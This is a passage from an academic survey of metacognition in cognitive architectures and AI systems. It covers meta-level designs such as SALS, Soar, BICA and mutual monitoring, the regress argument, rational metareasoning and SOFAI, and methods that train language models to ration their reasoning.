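Of the architectures that Nolte and colleagues reviewed, 54.1% have a single meta-level above the object level, and nearly a fifth do all their reasoning at one level. The table gives the numbers behind these shares, from the review's labels for 35 individual architectures. (The 54.1% is 20 out of 37, the larger total that the review sometimes uses.)

| Arrangement | Architectures | Examples |
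|---|---|---|
| One meta-level above the object level | 20 | MCL, Meta-AQUA, MIDCA |
| A single level that monitors and controls itself | 6 | BICA, Metacat |
| Several meta-levels that monitor one another | 3 | ACNF, Kennedy and Sloman's system |
| A stack of more than two levels | 1 | SALS |
| Not enough information | 5 | ISAAC, D20 |

Few designers say which arrangement they use, so one reviewer assigned the labels, and some are open to dispute. Kralik, Lee and colleagues agree in *Metacognition for a Common Model of Cognition* that MIDCA and CLARION have a separate module for metacognition. But they write that Soar and FORR (a system that learns which of its problem-solving rules of thumb to trust) essentially reuse their ordinary reasoning space, whereas Nolte and colleagues count both as two-level systems. Moving them would lower the two-level total from 20 to 18 and raise the other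 from 6 to 8.

The disagreement probably comes from two meanings of "level". It can mean a separate mechanism, or a role that the same mechanism has when it is applied to the agent's own reasoning. Meta-AQUA counts as a two-level system although it uses the same algorithm to explain stories and its own traces. Nolte and colleagues take such reuse as a sign that many researchers independently consider cognition and metacognition closely related. Reuse also saves work, since engineers can apply methods they already know.

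### The regress argument

The most common argument against a separate level is that it leads to an infinite regress. If thinking needs a monitor, and monitoring is a kind of thinking, then the monitor needs a monitor too. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Every process that reasons needs something to monitor it, because it can make mistakes or waste effort.
2. A monitor must be separate from the process it monitors.
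3. Monitoring is itself a process that reasons.
4. A monitor always sits above what it monitors, so two processes cannot monitor each other.

Together, these premises imply that the object level needs a meta-level, the meta-level needs a meta-meta-level, and so on without end. No real agent can have infinitely many levels, so at least one premise must be false.

Higher levels could be useful. For instance, a meta-meta-level could check whether the meta-level improves performance enough to justify its computing time. Nolte and colleagues also cite psychological evidence that people have "meta-metacognition", or cognition about their own metacognition. That evidence suggests that people can monitor their own monitoring, but it does not show that they have a separate mechanism for each level.

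The argument is strongest against the claim that reasoning *must* have a separate monitor. A designer who claims only that a monitor is often useful can accept that a second monitor might also be useful, and leave it out when its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. Existing systems stop the regress in several ways, each based on rejecting a different premise.

### Stopping at a fixed rule

A monitor does not have to reason. The counter in the tomato case adds up repetitions and triggers a handover at a set number. Because it only counts, a bad argument can't affect it. A programmer can also test it thoroughly in advance. Most two-level systems have no monitor for the meta-level, so their designers in effect treat it as reliable enough.

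A fixed rule can still be a bad one. If its threshold is too low, the counter will interrupt an agent that has a good reason to repeat an action, such as checking whether a pot has boiled. The counter cannot detect this error, so a person has to find it and change the threshold. The regress then ends with the designer, which makes the agent somewhat less autonomous.

A system can also limit the time its meta-level takes without adding another level. PRODIGY, a problem-solving program, learns rules that guide its search for solutions. A new rule can shorten the search, but PRODIGY must repeatedly check whether the rule applies, which also takes time. It uses traces of earlier problems to estimate how much time the rule would save, and adds the rule only if the saving exceeds the time spent on checks. This reduces wasted effort but does not correct mistakes in the estimate.

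### Stacking a few levels

A designer may instead accept that monitors need monitors, up to a point. SALS has five layers, and each layer above the lowest monitors and controls the one below it. The lowest contains built-in reactions and the next contains learned ones. Above them are deliberative, reflective and "super-reflective" layers.

Every change in a layer's store of knowledge passes through a buffer to the layer above, which records it as an event. The higher layer also receives a stream of the lower layer's physical and mental actions. SALS compares the states before and after an action to form hypotheses about what the action does, which it can use in later planning. The layers do not have to work in step, so one can continue while another processes what it has received.

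Five layers can catch mistakes that two would miss, including mistakes in the reflection itself, but nothing monitors the super-reflective layer at the top. Stopping at five, like stopping at two, makes sense only if errors become rarer or less harmful in the higher layers. That could be true if those layers have simpler work, but it needs testing in each system.

### Letting meta-levels watch one another

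In *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, Kennedy and Sloman reject the premise that a monitor must sit above what it monitors. They wanted an agent that could survive an attack on any part of its program, and a single meta-level at the top would be an obvious target. In their design, the components observe and protect each other, and the system has a model of all of them, including those that do the monitoring.

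Nolte and colleagues describe the first version, from 2002. It has two object levels, each with its own meta-level, and the meta-levels also monitor each other. During training, a meta-level creates a detector for each event in the traces and weights it by how often the event occurs, with 100% for an event that occurs in every cycle of reasoning. If such an event later fails to occur, the meta-level treats this as an anomaly, looks for the damaged rule that should have produced the event and tries to restore the rule from a backup.

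The 2003 version also treats unfamiliar activity as an anomaly, but it responds only if performance falls as well, for example if the agent's energy drops below the lowest level seen in training. This keeps it from trying to repair behaviour that is new but harmless.

Mutual monitoring makes training harder, because each meta-level behaves differently when it is learning, watching for faults or making a repair, and the other has to learn what is normal in each case. The two therefore switch between training and operation at different times, so that each can observe the other in both phases. A separate program also damages one of them on purpose so that the other can record what a normal repair looks like.

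Kennedy and Sloman admit that two meta-levels leave a gap. While one is faulty, it cannot observe the repairs that the other makes to it, so nothing checks whether those repairs are sound. Closing this gap requires a third meta-level to observe the repairs, but not an infinite stack, because the three can take turns watching and being watched.

Even three meta-levels protect best against faults that affect only one meta-level at a time. Each learns from experience what counts as normal, so if the system is already compromised during training, all three may learn to treat the fault as normal. Mutual monitoring also doubles or triples the machinery that engineers have to build and maintain.

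### Dropping the separate level

The remaining option is a single-level system, which has no separate monitor. It processes information about its own reasoning with the same mechanisms it uses for everything else.

The designers of BICA go further and argue that a separate module does not give an agent true metacognition, because when one module examines another's thinking, cognition has not turned on itself. This objection depends on what counts as the agent's self. Two modules of one agent can reasonably count as parts of the same self, just as its memory and planner do. The more practical question is whether an agent gains enough from a single mechanism to justify giving up a monitor that can keep working when the object level fails.

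## One reasoning process that can also reason about itself

John Laird, Christian Lebiere, Paul Rosenbloom and Andrea Stocco defend the single-level design in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*. They argue that cognition and metacognition differ only in what they are about. A chess player would use the same memories and the same kind of reasoning to think "my bishop is under attack" and then "I often overlook bishops". Such an agent needs only one reasoner, but that reasoner must have access to information about the agent's own processing.

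### The Common Model of Cognition

The proposal extends the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of a humanlike mind that researchers derived from features shared by several cognitive architectures. The model has three memories. *Working memory* contains the agent's current picture of its situation, its goals and the intermediate results of its reasoning. *Procedural memory* contains skills, usually as if-then rules. *Declarative memory* contains facts and experiences. Other modules handle perception and movement.

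Thinking happens in cycles, each lasting about 50 milliseconds in people. Procedural memory compares its rules with the contents of working memory and selects one action. The action changes working memory, and the new contents determine the next action. An action can also send a request to another module through a *buffer*, a reserved area of working memory. To recall a colleague's phone number, for example, an agent might put the colleague's name in the buffer for declarative memory. Declarative memory returns the best match to the buffer, where a rule can use it.

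Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, writes that complex thought comes from sequences of these cycles, without extra modules for planning, language or metacognition. But in the original Common Model, working memory contained only the agent's goals and the state of its task. Since rules respond only to working memory, such an agent could work on a problem but had no information about how its own thinking was going.

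### Three additions to the model

Laird and his co-authors propose three additions to supply that information. One is a status report from each module, which appears in working memory. It might indicate that a retrieval failed, that a result is uncertain, or that memory seems to contain an answer it has not yet produced.

They illustrate these reports with Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The agent recalls "tripe", along with a report from memory that the word is uncommon. It then tries to remember a day when "tripe" was the answer. It can't, but it gets a report that the word is very familiar. The agent reasons that an uncommon word would be familiar only if it had come up in an earlier game, so it rejects "tripe" and looks for another word.

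Status reports describe only the present, so the proposal also includes episodic memory, an ordered record of what working memory contained in the past. Finally, the proposal adds a way to represent hypothetical situations. These must resemble real situations closely enough for the agent's ordinary rules to apply, but they must also be marked as hypothetical. A robot that imagines a closed door being open should be able to plan a route through it, but should not try to drive through while the door is still closed.

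Soar comes closest to having all three. Sigma, an architecture that combines symbols with probabilities, and ACT-R each have some of them.

| Addition | Soar | Sigma | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status reports | Yes, including failures to select an action | Yes, including failures to select an action and how desirable a situation is | Yes, but none from procedural memory |
| Episodic memory | Yes | Partly, within a single declarative memory | Partly, within a single declarative memory |
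| Hypothetical situations | Yes | Yes | No built-in mechanism; programmers reserve parts of working memory for them |

### How an impasse in Soar starts metareasoning

Soar chooses between *operators*, which are possible actions such as moving a block or retrieving a memory. Laird (2022) explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that some rules propose operators, others compare them, and others carry out the one Soar selects. A fixed procedure makes the selection.

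An *impasse* arises when the rules don't provide enough knowledge to continue. There may be no proposed operator, or several with no clear preference between them, or a selected operator that no rule can immediately carry out. Soar then adds a *substate* to working memory. The substate records the type of impasse and links to the situation in which it arose.

Suppose a robot has to reach a distant room and could go through any of several neighbouring rooms. If it has no rules for comparing them, it reaches an impasse. In the substate, it simulates moving into each room and judges how close that would bring it to its destination. It then records a preference for the best room. This resolves the impasse, so Soar removes the substate and the robot sets off. The robot makes decisions in the substate with the same procedure as everywhere else. If it reaches another impasse there, Soar creates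 another substate.

Soar also keeps responding to the outside world during this process. If an agent is comparing blocks for a tower and someone takes away all but one, the impasse ends immediately because there is nothing left to compare.

When a substate produces a result, Soar can learn from it through *chunking*. It traces the result back through the rules that produced it to find the facts in the original situation that the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. The next time the robot is in a similar position, it can choose the right room without an impasse. Soar does not use chunking when a decision in the substate relied on numerical estimates of reward, because the same situation might then lead to a different result.

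It is debatable how much of this is metacognition. The impasse is a fact about the robot's own knowledge, but most of the reasoning in the substate is about rooms. Laird and his co-authors also count it as metareasoning when a chess program tries out moves on imagined boards. If metacognition is defined by what the reasoning is about, the only parts that clearly qualify are those about the program's inability to choose. Laird rates Soar's metacognition as "partial" because its built-in ability is for reasoning about action, and many Soar agents lack the additional knowledge they would need to reason about, for example, what they know.

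Impasses also reveal only missing or conflicting knowledge. An agent with a bad rule that clearly recommends one action will take that action without an impasse. In the tomato case, Jev always had a highest-scoring action, so a check for ties would not have stopped it from going in circles.

### A robot reviews its own work

In another example from Laird and his co-authors, a one-armed robot has finished moving leftovers from a kitchen counter to the refrigerator. For each item, it opened the door, fetched the item, put it inside and closed the door again. It made no mistakes and had no impasse, but it wasted a lot of effort opening and closing the door.

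Metacognition starts when an instructor tells the robot to improve. The comment enters working memory through perception and triggers a rule that recommends reviewing the task. The robot retrieves the record of its behaviour from episodic memory and finds that it was repeatedly in the same situation, because it closed the door after one item and immediately reopened it for the next. It imagines that it has just stored an item and has others left, and suppresses the action of closing the door. Its ordinary learning mechanism turns this into a rule for similar situations. The robot then ends the metacognition by removing the instructor's comment from working memory, and returns to its normal activities.

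The example is an illustration, not an experiment, but Soar agents have some of the same abilities. Laird cites work by Mohan (2015) that combined episodic memory, metareasoning and chunking to let an agent learn new rules from a single past experience.

The robot becomes more efficient, but the example only weakly supports greater autonomy because the instructor had to start the process. Laird and his co-authors say that unexpected results can also trigger metacognition, but none occurred here. The robot also needs to know how to review a record of its behaviour, and the proposal does not specify in detail where this knowledge comes from.

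### What the single process gains and gives up

The main advantage is that designers can reuse what they have already built. When the agent reasons about itself, it can draw on everything it has learned from its tasks. It can still perceive and act, so it can ask a person for help partway through. The usual learning mechanisms store what it discovers in its long-term memories. The design also avoids the regress of monitors.

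In return, Laird and his co-authors accept that an agent cannot inspect its long-term memories directly and can reason only about what reaches working memory. They argue that this restriction makes processing efficient and is consistent with neural models of memory. But it also makes some faults harder to find. The refrigerator robot can't search its rules for the one that closes the door, so it has to infer the problem from what it did, whereas Kennedy and Sloman's agents can look directly for a damaged rule.

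Laird notes that Soar's episodic memory does not store substates, so an agent can recall the situation in which it made a choice but not the deliberation behind it. According to Nolte and colleagues, the explanation given is that Soar can reconstruct substates from the data it does store. Reconstruction may be harder once chunking has replaced the deliberation with a rule.

The restriction also covers the numbers an architecture attaches to its memories, such as how recently and how often the agent has used each one. These numbers help determine which memory the agent retrieves, but the agent's rules cannot read them. The agent can learn about them only indirectly, such as by timing a retrieval. Laird suggests that an architecture could show the agent the strength of a retrieved memory as a sign of confidence. He is more wary of letting the agent change that number, because this would interfere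 with the processes that maintain it.

A single process also has to divide its time between doing its task and thinking about the task. Laird and his co-authors acknowledge that an urgent task may leave no time for metacognition, in which case the agent has to review its behaviour afterwards.

The same researchers have not ruled out new modules. In *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion*, Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2024) suggested a "metacognitive assessment" module that would detect such things as surprise and familiarity. They left open whether it should be a separate module or a set of sensors spread across the existing ones. The 2025 proposal describes this module as compatible with its approach, presumably because the module would supply information and leave most of the reasoning to the ordinary cycle. So both these researchers and supporters of a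 separate level can accept built-in sensors, and they disagree mainly about where an agent should reason about itself.

### Can a faulty process check itself?

One objection is that if an agent misinterprets evidence when solving a problem, it may misinterpret the evidence about its solution in the same way.

Supporters of a single process can reply that two pieces of reasoning may use the same mechanism without sharing every mistake, because many faults are in particular rules. The refrigerator robot had a wasteful rule for closing the door, but its rules for comparing past situations worked properly. The agent's rules also can't alter some of its monitoring. In Soar, a fixed procedure detects impasses, and rules can read a module's status report but can't change it. A bad rule can still prevent an impasse by recommending the wrong action.

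Outside information can help correct such confident errors. Laird and his co-authors list sources such as the results of the agent's own actions, comments from other agents, and books about how people think. But the agent must still interpret this information with its own rules, and if those are damaged, it may ignore a correct warning. The reply is therefore convincing for gaps in knowledge and isolated mistakes, but much weaker for sabotage or a bias that affects all of the agent's reasoning.

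### BICA's mental states

BICA also has a single component for cognition and metacognition, in keeping with its designers' view that true metacognition is cognition applied to itself. According to Nolte and colleagues, BICA keeps thoughts about the world separate from thoughts about those thoughts by using *mental states*, each of which represents a mind from a particular point of view.

The state called I-Now represents the agent's present thoughts. If the agent intends to drive somewhere, I-Next represents the situation it expects on arrival. I-Now changes during the journey, for example to show the remaining distance, and episodic memory stores the changes. Other states represent other people, such as He-Now-She-Now, which is the agent's simulation of what a man currently believes about a woman's state of mind.

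Metacognition involves a state called I-Meta. It stays separate from I-Now until the agent has to think about its own thinking, and then briefly takes over I-Now's role. The component that processes the agent's other thoughts can then process this one. Like the marks on hypothetical situations in the Common Model proposal, the labels keep the agent from confusing what it imagines or remembers with what is happening now.

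BICA gives only limited support to its designers' argument about true metacognition. I-Meta can directly change the contents of other mental states, so it acts as a temporary meta-level. Meta-AQUA uses the same algorithm at both its levels, so it arguably turns cognition on itself too. The distinction between the two systems therefore depends heavily on what designers count as one component. A detailed account of how BICA processes its mental states might clarify this, but Nolte and colleagues found very little about that processing in 11 reports.

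### Metacognition as a skill that improves with practice

If an agent uses its ordinary learning mechanisms on its own thinking, its metacognition should improve with practice, like any other skill. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) develops a theory of how this happens in people and uses ACT-R to describe the mechanism.

Conway-Smith defines metacognitive control more narrowly than most researchers, as control that serves an explicit goal about one's own mental processes. Someone who concentrates on their breathing to steady their attention is using metacognitive control, even if steadier attention serves a further purpose, such as feeling less anxious. Directing one's thoughts towards finding a coffee shop does not count, because that goal is in the outside world.

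In this theory, a beginner starts with an instruction in declarative memory, such as "when your mind wanders, return to the sound of the bell". The beginner has to retrieve the instruction and follow it step by step, which is slow and takes up working memory. With practice, ACT-R combines pairs of rules used one after the other into a single rule, so it no longer has to retrieve the instruction between them. The new rule starts with a low priority, which rises each time ACT-R learns the rule again, until it replaces the original pair. Eventually, wandering attention is enough to trigger the return to the bell.

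Conway-Smith uses the same mechanism to explain how training can interrupt rumination. One worrying thought may lead to another indefinitely if the person has no rule for stopping, much as Jev had no rule for abandoning the microwave. Training can create a rule that detects the pattern and moves attention elsewhere.

Practice does not always preserve metacognition in this way. When Soar learns which room to enter, the new rule responds to the rooms and the destination, so the robot no longer has to deal with a gap in its knowledge. The rule for a wandering mind, by contrast, still responds to the person's own mental state and changes it. An automatic routine can therefore involve monitoring and control, but only if the agent's own processing triggers it.

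The evidence for the theory is mostly indirect. Conway-Smith cites an experiment by Ramamurthy and Blaser (2017), who explicitly told people where to direct their attention during visual tasks. The participants then did a task designed to prevent both visual cues and deliberate choice from guiding their attention, and they still attended to the locations they had practised. This suggests that attention can become automatic through practice, but the participants were attending to a display, not their own thoughts.

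In a study by Jahn and colleagues (2023), people listened to six sounds at once and practised focusing on one, switching between them and attending to several together. They did this for 12 minutes twice a day. After five days, their attention was faster, more accurate and more flexible than that of a control group. Automatic rules could explain the improvement, but so could other kinds of learning.

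Conway-Smith reports no new experiments but proposes one in which about 120 adults would attend seven sessions over two weeks. Some would practise a metacognitive strategy, while a control group would see the same materials without practising. If the theory is right, the time needed to apply the strategy should follow a power law, T = aN^(−b), where T is the time taken on attempt N, a is the time taken on the first attempt, and b measures how quickly the person improves. With invented values of 8 seconds for a and 0.5 for b, the first attempt would take 8 seconds, the fourth 4 and the sixteenth 2. The strategy should also feel easier with practice.

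Practice produces this curve in many physical and mental skills, so finding it here would support the claim that people learn metacognition in a similar way. It would not show that they use a single process for cognition and metacognition, since a separate meta-level could also become faster with practice.

Conway-Smith recommends a similar combination of automatic and deliberate control for artificial agents. Signals that are easy to compute, such as low confidence or a conflict between possible answers, would routinely guide the agent and trigger more demanding checks only when necessary. The agent would also learn from experience which strategies work best in which situations, and the effective ones would take less effort with practice.

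## Metacognition as choosing which computations are worth their cost

An agent that notices its confidence is low still has to decide whether a closer look is worth the time. Researchers who draw on decision theory consider this choice central to metacognition. They treat thinking as a kind of action that uses time or energy and is worthwhile only if the agent ends up doing something better than it would have done otherwise.

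The idea dates from 1968. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson derived it from the theory of the value of information, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed it to direct a chess program's search. Good later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that make the best possible choice of what to compute before they act. Eric Horvitz and others developed the idea for artificial intelligence in the 1980s, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it a general form in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991).

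### The value of a computation

Russell and Wefald's central quantity is the *value of computation*. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula for it that amounts to this:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after the computation − expected value of the best action now − cost of the computation

The agent doesn't know the result in advance, so it averages over the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

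Suppose an agent must choose between action A, which is worth 5, and action B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. B is worth 4 on average, so an agent that acts now should choose A. A computation would reveal what B is worth. Half the time the answer would be 8 and the agent would switch to B, and half the time it would be 0 and the agent would keep A. Computing first therefore yields 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 on average, which is 1.5 more than acting now, so the agent should do it if it costs less than 1.5.

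This gain comes entirely from cases where the agent changes its choice. If B were worth either 0 or 4, the computation would still remove the agent's uncertainty about B, but the agent would choose A either way, so the computation would gain it nothing. An agent that thinks harder whenever it is unsure will therefore waste effort on questions whose answers can't change what it does.

The agent performs the available computation with the highest value, or stops thinking and acts if none has a positive value.

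### Why looking one step ahead fails

The easiest way to apply the formula is to value each computation as if it were the last one before acting. This can go wrong when a decision depends on several facts together.

Let A again be worth 5, and let B be worth 3 plus two unknown terms, each of which is either +1.5 or −1.5 with equal chance. Learning one term changes the expected value of B to 4.5 or 1.5. Both are below 5, so the agent would still choose A, and learning one term alone gains nothing. But a quarter of the time both terms are positive and B is worth 6, which is 1 more than A. Learning both terms therefore gains 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 on average, before computation costs. An agent that looks only one computation ahead misses this gain because it sees no benefit in learning the first term.

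The agent can do better still by learning one term and then learning the second only if the first is positive, because B is worth at most 3 if the first term is negative. The agent then performs 1.5 computations on average instead of two, and the plan is worthwhile if each computation costs less than about 0.17.

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald called the one-step assumption "untenable in general", but they still used it in a program for the board game Othello. The program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. So the shortcut can work well in practice, presumably where a single computation is often enough to change a decision. Hay and colleagues also proved that the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late, because the best possible policy continues computing whenever the rule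 does.

### Metareasoning as a sequence of decisions

To avoid stopping too early, an agent has to value a computation partly by what it makes possible later. Hay and colleagues treat metareasoning as a sequential decision problem. The agent's state consists of the results of all its computations so far. In each state, it can either perform another computation at a fixed cost or stop and take the action that looks best. A *policy* specifies what to do in every state, and the best policy maximises the expected value of the final action minus the total cost of computation. In the example with two unknown terms, an agent following the best policy would learn the first term because a positive result makes the second worth learning.

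Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the first example, knowing B's exact value gains 1.5. If the agent could learn about B only through small computations that cost 0.1 each, the best policy would perform at most 15 of them on average.

In a single case, however, there may be no fixed limit on the number of computations. Suppose that one option succeeds half the time, the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent can simulate the second option as often as it likes. A simulated failure cancels out a simulated success, so after equal numbers of each the agent is as uncertain as it was at the start. It can't recover the resources it has already used, so if simulating was worthwhile at the start, it still is. The best policy is certain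 to stop eventually, but any limit set in advance will sometimes stop it too early.

The agent also cannot score each computation separately, because a computation's value depends on the other options. In another example from Hay and colleagues, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option 3 has a known value. If option 3 is very poor, the agent should investigate option 1 first. If option 3 is worth about 1, the agent should start with option 2, because option 3 is now a better fallback if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25.

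Exact solutions are usually impractical. With 20 possible computations that each have two possible results, there are 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) states, because the agent may have skipped each computation or obtained either result. Finding the best policy also uses resources. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, point out that resources used for metareasoning are no longer available for carrying out the solution, so an agent must also decide how much metareasoning to do. This leads to a regress like the regress of monitors, except that the problem at each level is resource use rather than error.

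Designers therefore use approximations. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations but only about one option at a time. It would solve the example with two unknown terms, because both concern B. In simulated choices among 25 options, the blinkered policy did significantly better than the one-step rule and the other methods they compared.

Hay and colleagues also tested a related method in the board game Go. The program Pachi chooses a move by simulating many games, normally using a rule designed for gamblers choosing between slot machines to decide which moves to simulate. A gambler loses money on every bad machine, so the rule avoids options that look poor. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and the rule has no natural stopping point. Hay and colleagues instead chose the first move of each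 simulated game by estimating how much the simulation might improve the decision, and stopped when the estimate fell below a threshold. On a small board, their version won up to 64% of its games against the usual one. The advantage was greatest with a moderate number of simulations. With very few, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the simulations saved for later moves added little.

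### Bounded optimality

If perfect metareasoning takes too much computation, designers need another standard for a good agent. Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed one in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). An agent is *bounded optimal* if no other program its machine could run would do better on average in the environments it is meant for. The standard applies to the whole program, so it already includes the time spent on metareasoning.

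A bounded-optimal agent does not have to calculate the value of any computation. In the tomato case, interrupting Jev at the third repetition might give the best average results that the agent's hardware allows. The simple counter would then be part of the best program, and calculating whether to interrupt would only slow the agent down. For some machines and tasks, the best program might have no meta-level.

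Such a program is hard to find. Designers or a training process have to search for it in advance, and the result depends on the environments used in the search. A program that is ideal for one set of conditions may do badly when they change, so an agent will be adaptable only if its program was judged under changing conditions from the start.

### Stopping rules

*Anytime algorithms* have an answer ready at any time and improve it as they run, so metareasoning reduces to deciding when to stop. Cox and Raja's planner, which can keep improving its plan, has to make this decision.

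In the late 1980s, Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy studied how to plan with anytime algorithms, which can be stopped at any point and usually give better answers the longer they run. A designer can run such an algorithm on many problems and record how good its answers usually are after each length of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a route planner's best route is worth 60 points after one second, 80 after two, 90 after three and 95 after four, and that each second of delay subtracts 8 points. The third second adds 10 points, more than the 8 lost to delay, but the fourth adds only 5, so the planner should stop after three seconds.

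This rule is safe only if the improvements keep getting smaller. If the planner usually found a far better route in the fifth second, an agent that stopped after the third would miss it, again because it looked only one step ahead. The recorded figures are averages, so an agent may also need to check its progress on the current problem.

An agent that can plan and act at the same time must also decide when to wait and think further, and how many steps of an unfinished plan to commit to. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* examines both decisions. Making them carefully reduced the total time to reach a goal in several benchmark domains.

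### Choosing between a fast and a slow solver

An agent can also make one larger choice, between accepting a quick answer and working out a slower one. In 2021, Grady Booch, Francesca Rossi and colleagues proposed an architecture for this called SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"). They based it on psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A fast solver always answers first, using past experience. A separate metacognitive module then decides whether to run a slow solver, which reasons about the problem.

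In *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), the module decides in two phases. In the first, it accepts the fast solver's answer if that solver's confidence is high enough for the reward at stake, or if there is too little time for anything else. Otherwise, it compares the expected rewards of the two solvers and runs the slow one only if the extra reward is greater than the cost. This second phase applies the value of computation, treating the whole slow solver as a single computation. The quick first phase keeps the module from spending much effort on easy decisions.

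*Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested SOFAI on finding paths through grids with hidden penalties. The tests used 10 grids, with 500 paths in each, and five versions of the fast solver that differed in how often they moved at random. The table shows the averages for the version that moved at random a quarter of the time. Rewards are negative because penalties outweigh gains, so numbers closer to zero are better.

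| Solver | Time per path (milliseconds) | Reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 70 | −122 | 9.4 |

Here SOFAI beat the slow solver on every measure. A second set of runs in the same paper varied how readily the module called the slow solver. In 59 of the 60 combinations of settings, the slow solver alone earned a better average reward than SOFAI, although SOFAI was usually faster. The evidence that SOFAI saves time is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes better decisions.

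SOFAI did adjust to the quality of its fast solver. It continued to rely mostly on the slow solver when the fast one moved entirely at random, but used better fast solvers more as experience accumulated. The version of the fast solver that never moved at random sometimes got stuck in loops, much as Jev did, and SOFAI then called the slow solver more often. This is a form of adaptability, though the grids did not change during a run.

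SOFAI has also solved planning problems, with a language model called Plansformer as the fast solver. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* reports results on 600 problems from six domains. With LPG, a conventional planner, as the slow solver, SOFAI solved all the problems and found the shortest plan for 76% of them. LPG alone also solved them all but found the shortest plan for only 46%. It was faster, however, averaging 0.66 seconds compared with SOFAI's 2.44. These results provide little evidence about weighing the benefits of more computation against the resources it uses, because the metacognitive module never reached its second phase. It accepted Plansformer's plan if a checker found it correct, and otherwise ran the slow planner if there was time.

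A version for language models also relies on a checker. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model feedback on its mistakes and let it try again up to a fixed number of times. If it still failed or stopped improving, the system passed the problem to a *reasoning model*, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. On networks of 25 points, the combined system solved 42% of the problems and the reasoning model alone solved 2%. On repairing faulty programs, the figures were 70–73% and 37–40%. But the combined system received feedback on exactly which connections or program tests had failed, while the reasoning model alone received none. Much of the improvement may come from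 that feedback rather than from choosing well when to use more computation.

### How people ration their thinking

Psychologists have used the same theory to explain human thinking. Their models are called *resource-rational* because they assume that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. In *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning* (2017), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people learn to predict how accurate each mental strategy will be on a given kind of problem and how long it will take, and choose the one that best balances accuracy and time. The model accounts for findings in areas such as arithmetic and decision-making, including how people's choices of strategy change with experience.

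Frederick Callaway, Griffiths and colleagues tested a related model of planning in 2022. People planned routes on a screen and had to uncover the value of each location with the mouse, which let the researchers see which locations people considered and in what order. People's planning broadly matched the best policy and adapted to the structure of the problem in ways that no single rule of thumb could explain. But it also departed from the best policy systematically, perhaps because of mental limits that the model leaves out.

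Nobody can observe the cost of a thought directly, and researchers who estimate it from the behaviour they want to explain can make almost any amount of thinking look rational. The order of mouse movements provides a stricter test, because a single cost can't fit every possible order of steps. But uncovering a number on a screen may differ from working something out in one's head.

Rakefet Ackerman and Valerie Thompson (2017) start instead from the signals people use. Shakarian describes several, including a feeling that an answer is right and a judgement of whether a problem can be solved. People return to such judgements repeatedly as they decide whether to continue, give up or ask for help. In earlier work, Ackerman proposed that people settle for less confidence in an answer the longer they have worked on it. This could be sensible, since slow progress suggests that more time won't help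 much.

The two approaches are compatible. Resource-rational models describe how people should weigh the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes, and Ackerman and Thompson describe the information people use to do this. That information can be wrong. For example, a problem may feel easy only because it looks familiar, and someone who trusts that feeling will stop too soon even if they weigh everything else correctly.

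### Training language models to reason less on easy questions

De Sabbata and colleagues trained language models with a reward based on the value of computation. The reward for a piece of written reasoning is its benefit minus its cost. The benefit is the increase in the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and the cost is proportional to the length of the reasoning. If reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the benefit is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. On an easier question, where reasoning raises it from 0.90 to 0.95, the benefit is only about 0.05, so lengthy reasoning is not worthwhile.

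In each round of training, the model wrote four pieces of reasoning for every question, and the researchers trained it on those with above-average rewards. After five rounds, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters answered 63.5% of test questions correctly, using 146 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. An established method that rewards only correct answers reached 61.9% with 215 tokens. The new method also increased the difference in reasoning length between hard and easy questions, so the model had not just learned to write less about everything.

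The calculation requires the correct answer, which is available only in training. Once trained, the model relies on habits that worked well on similar questions rather than estimating the value of thinking further. This is closer to bounded optimality than to the explicit comparison in SOFAI. Oh and Gobet note that the method makes better use of the model's existing reasoning and adds no new metacognitive component.

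More recently, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a separate controller and left the reasoning model unchanged. Between paragraphs, the controller reads the reasoning so far and chooses whether the model should continue, be more concise, skip unnecessary steps or conclude. Training rewarded short reasoning only when the answer was correct. With the model used in training, average accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points and the amount of text fell by 53.3%. The controller also worked with models it had not been trained with, although with one larger model it shortened the reasoning by 45.6% without improving accuracy. Such methods are needed, since *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) finds that reasoning models fail to ration their computation across questions.

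### What the theory leaves open

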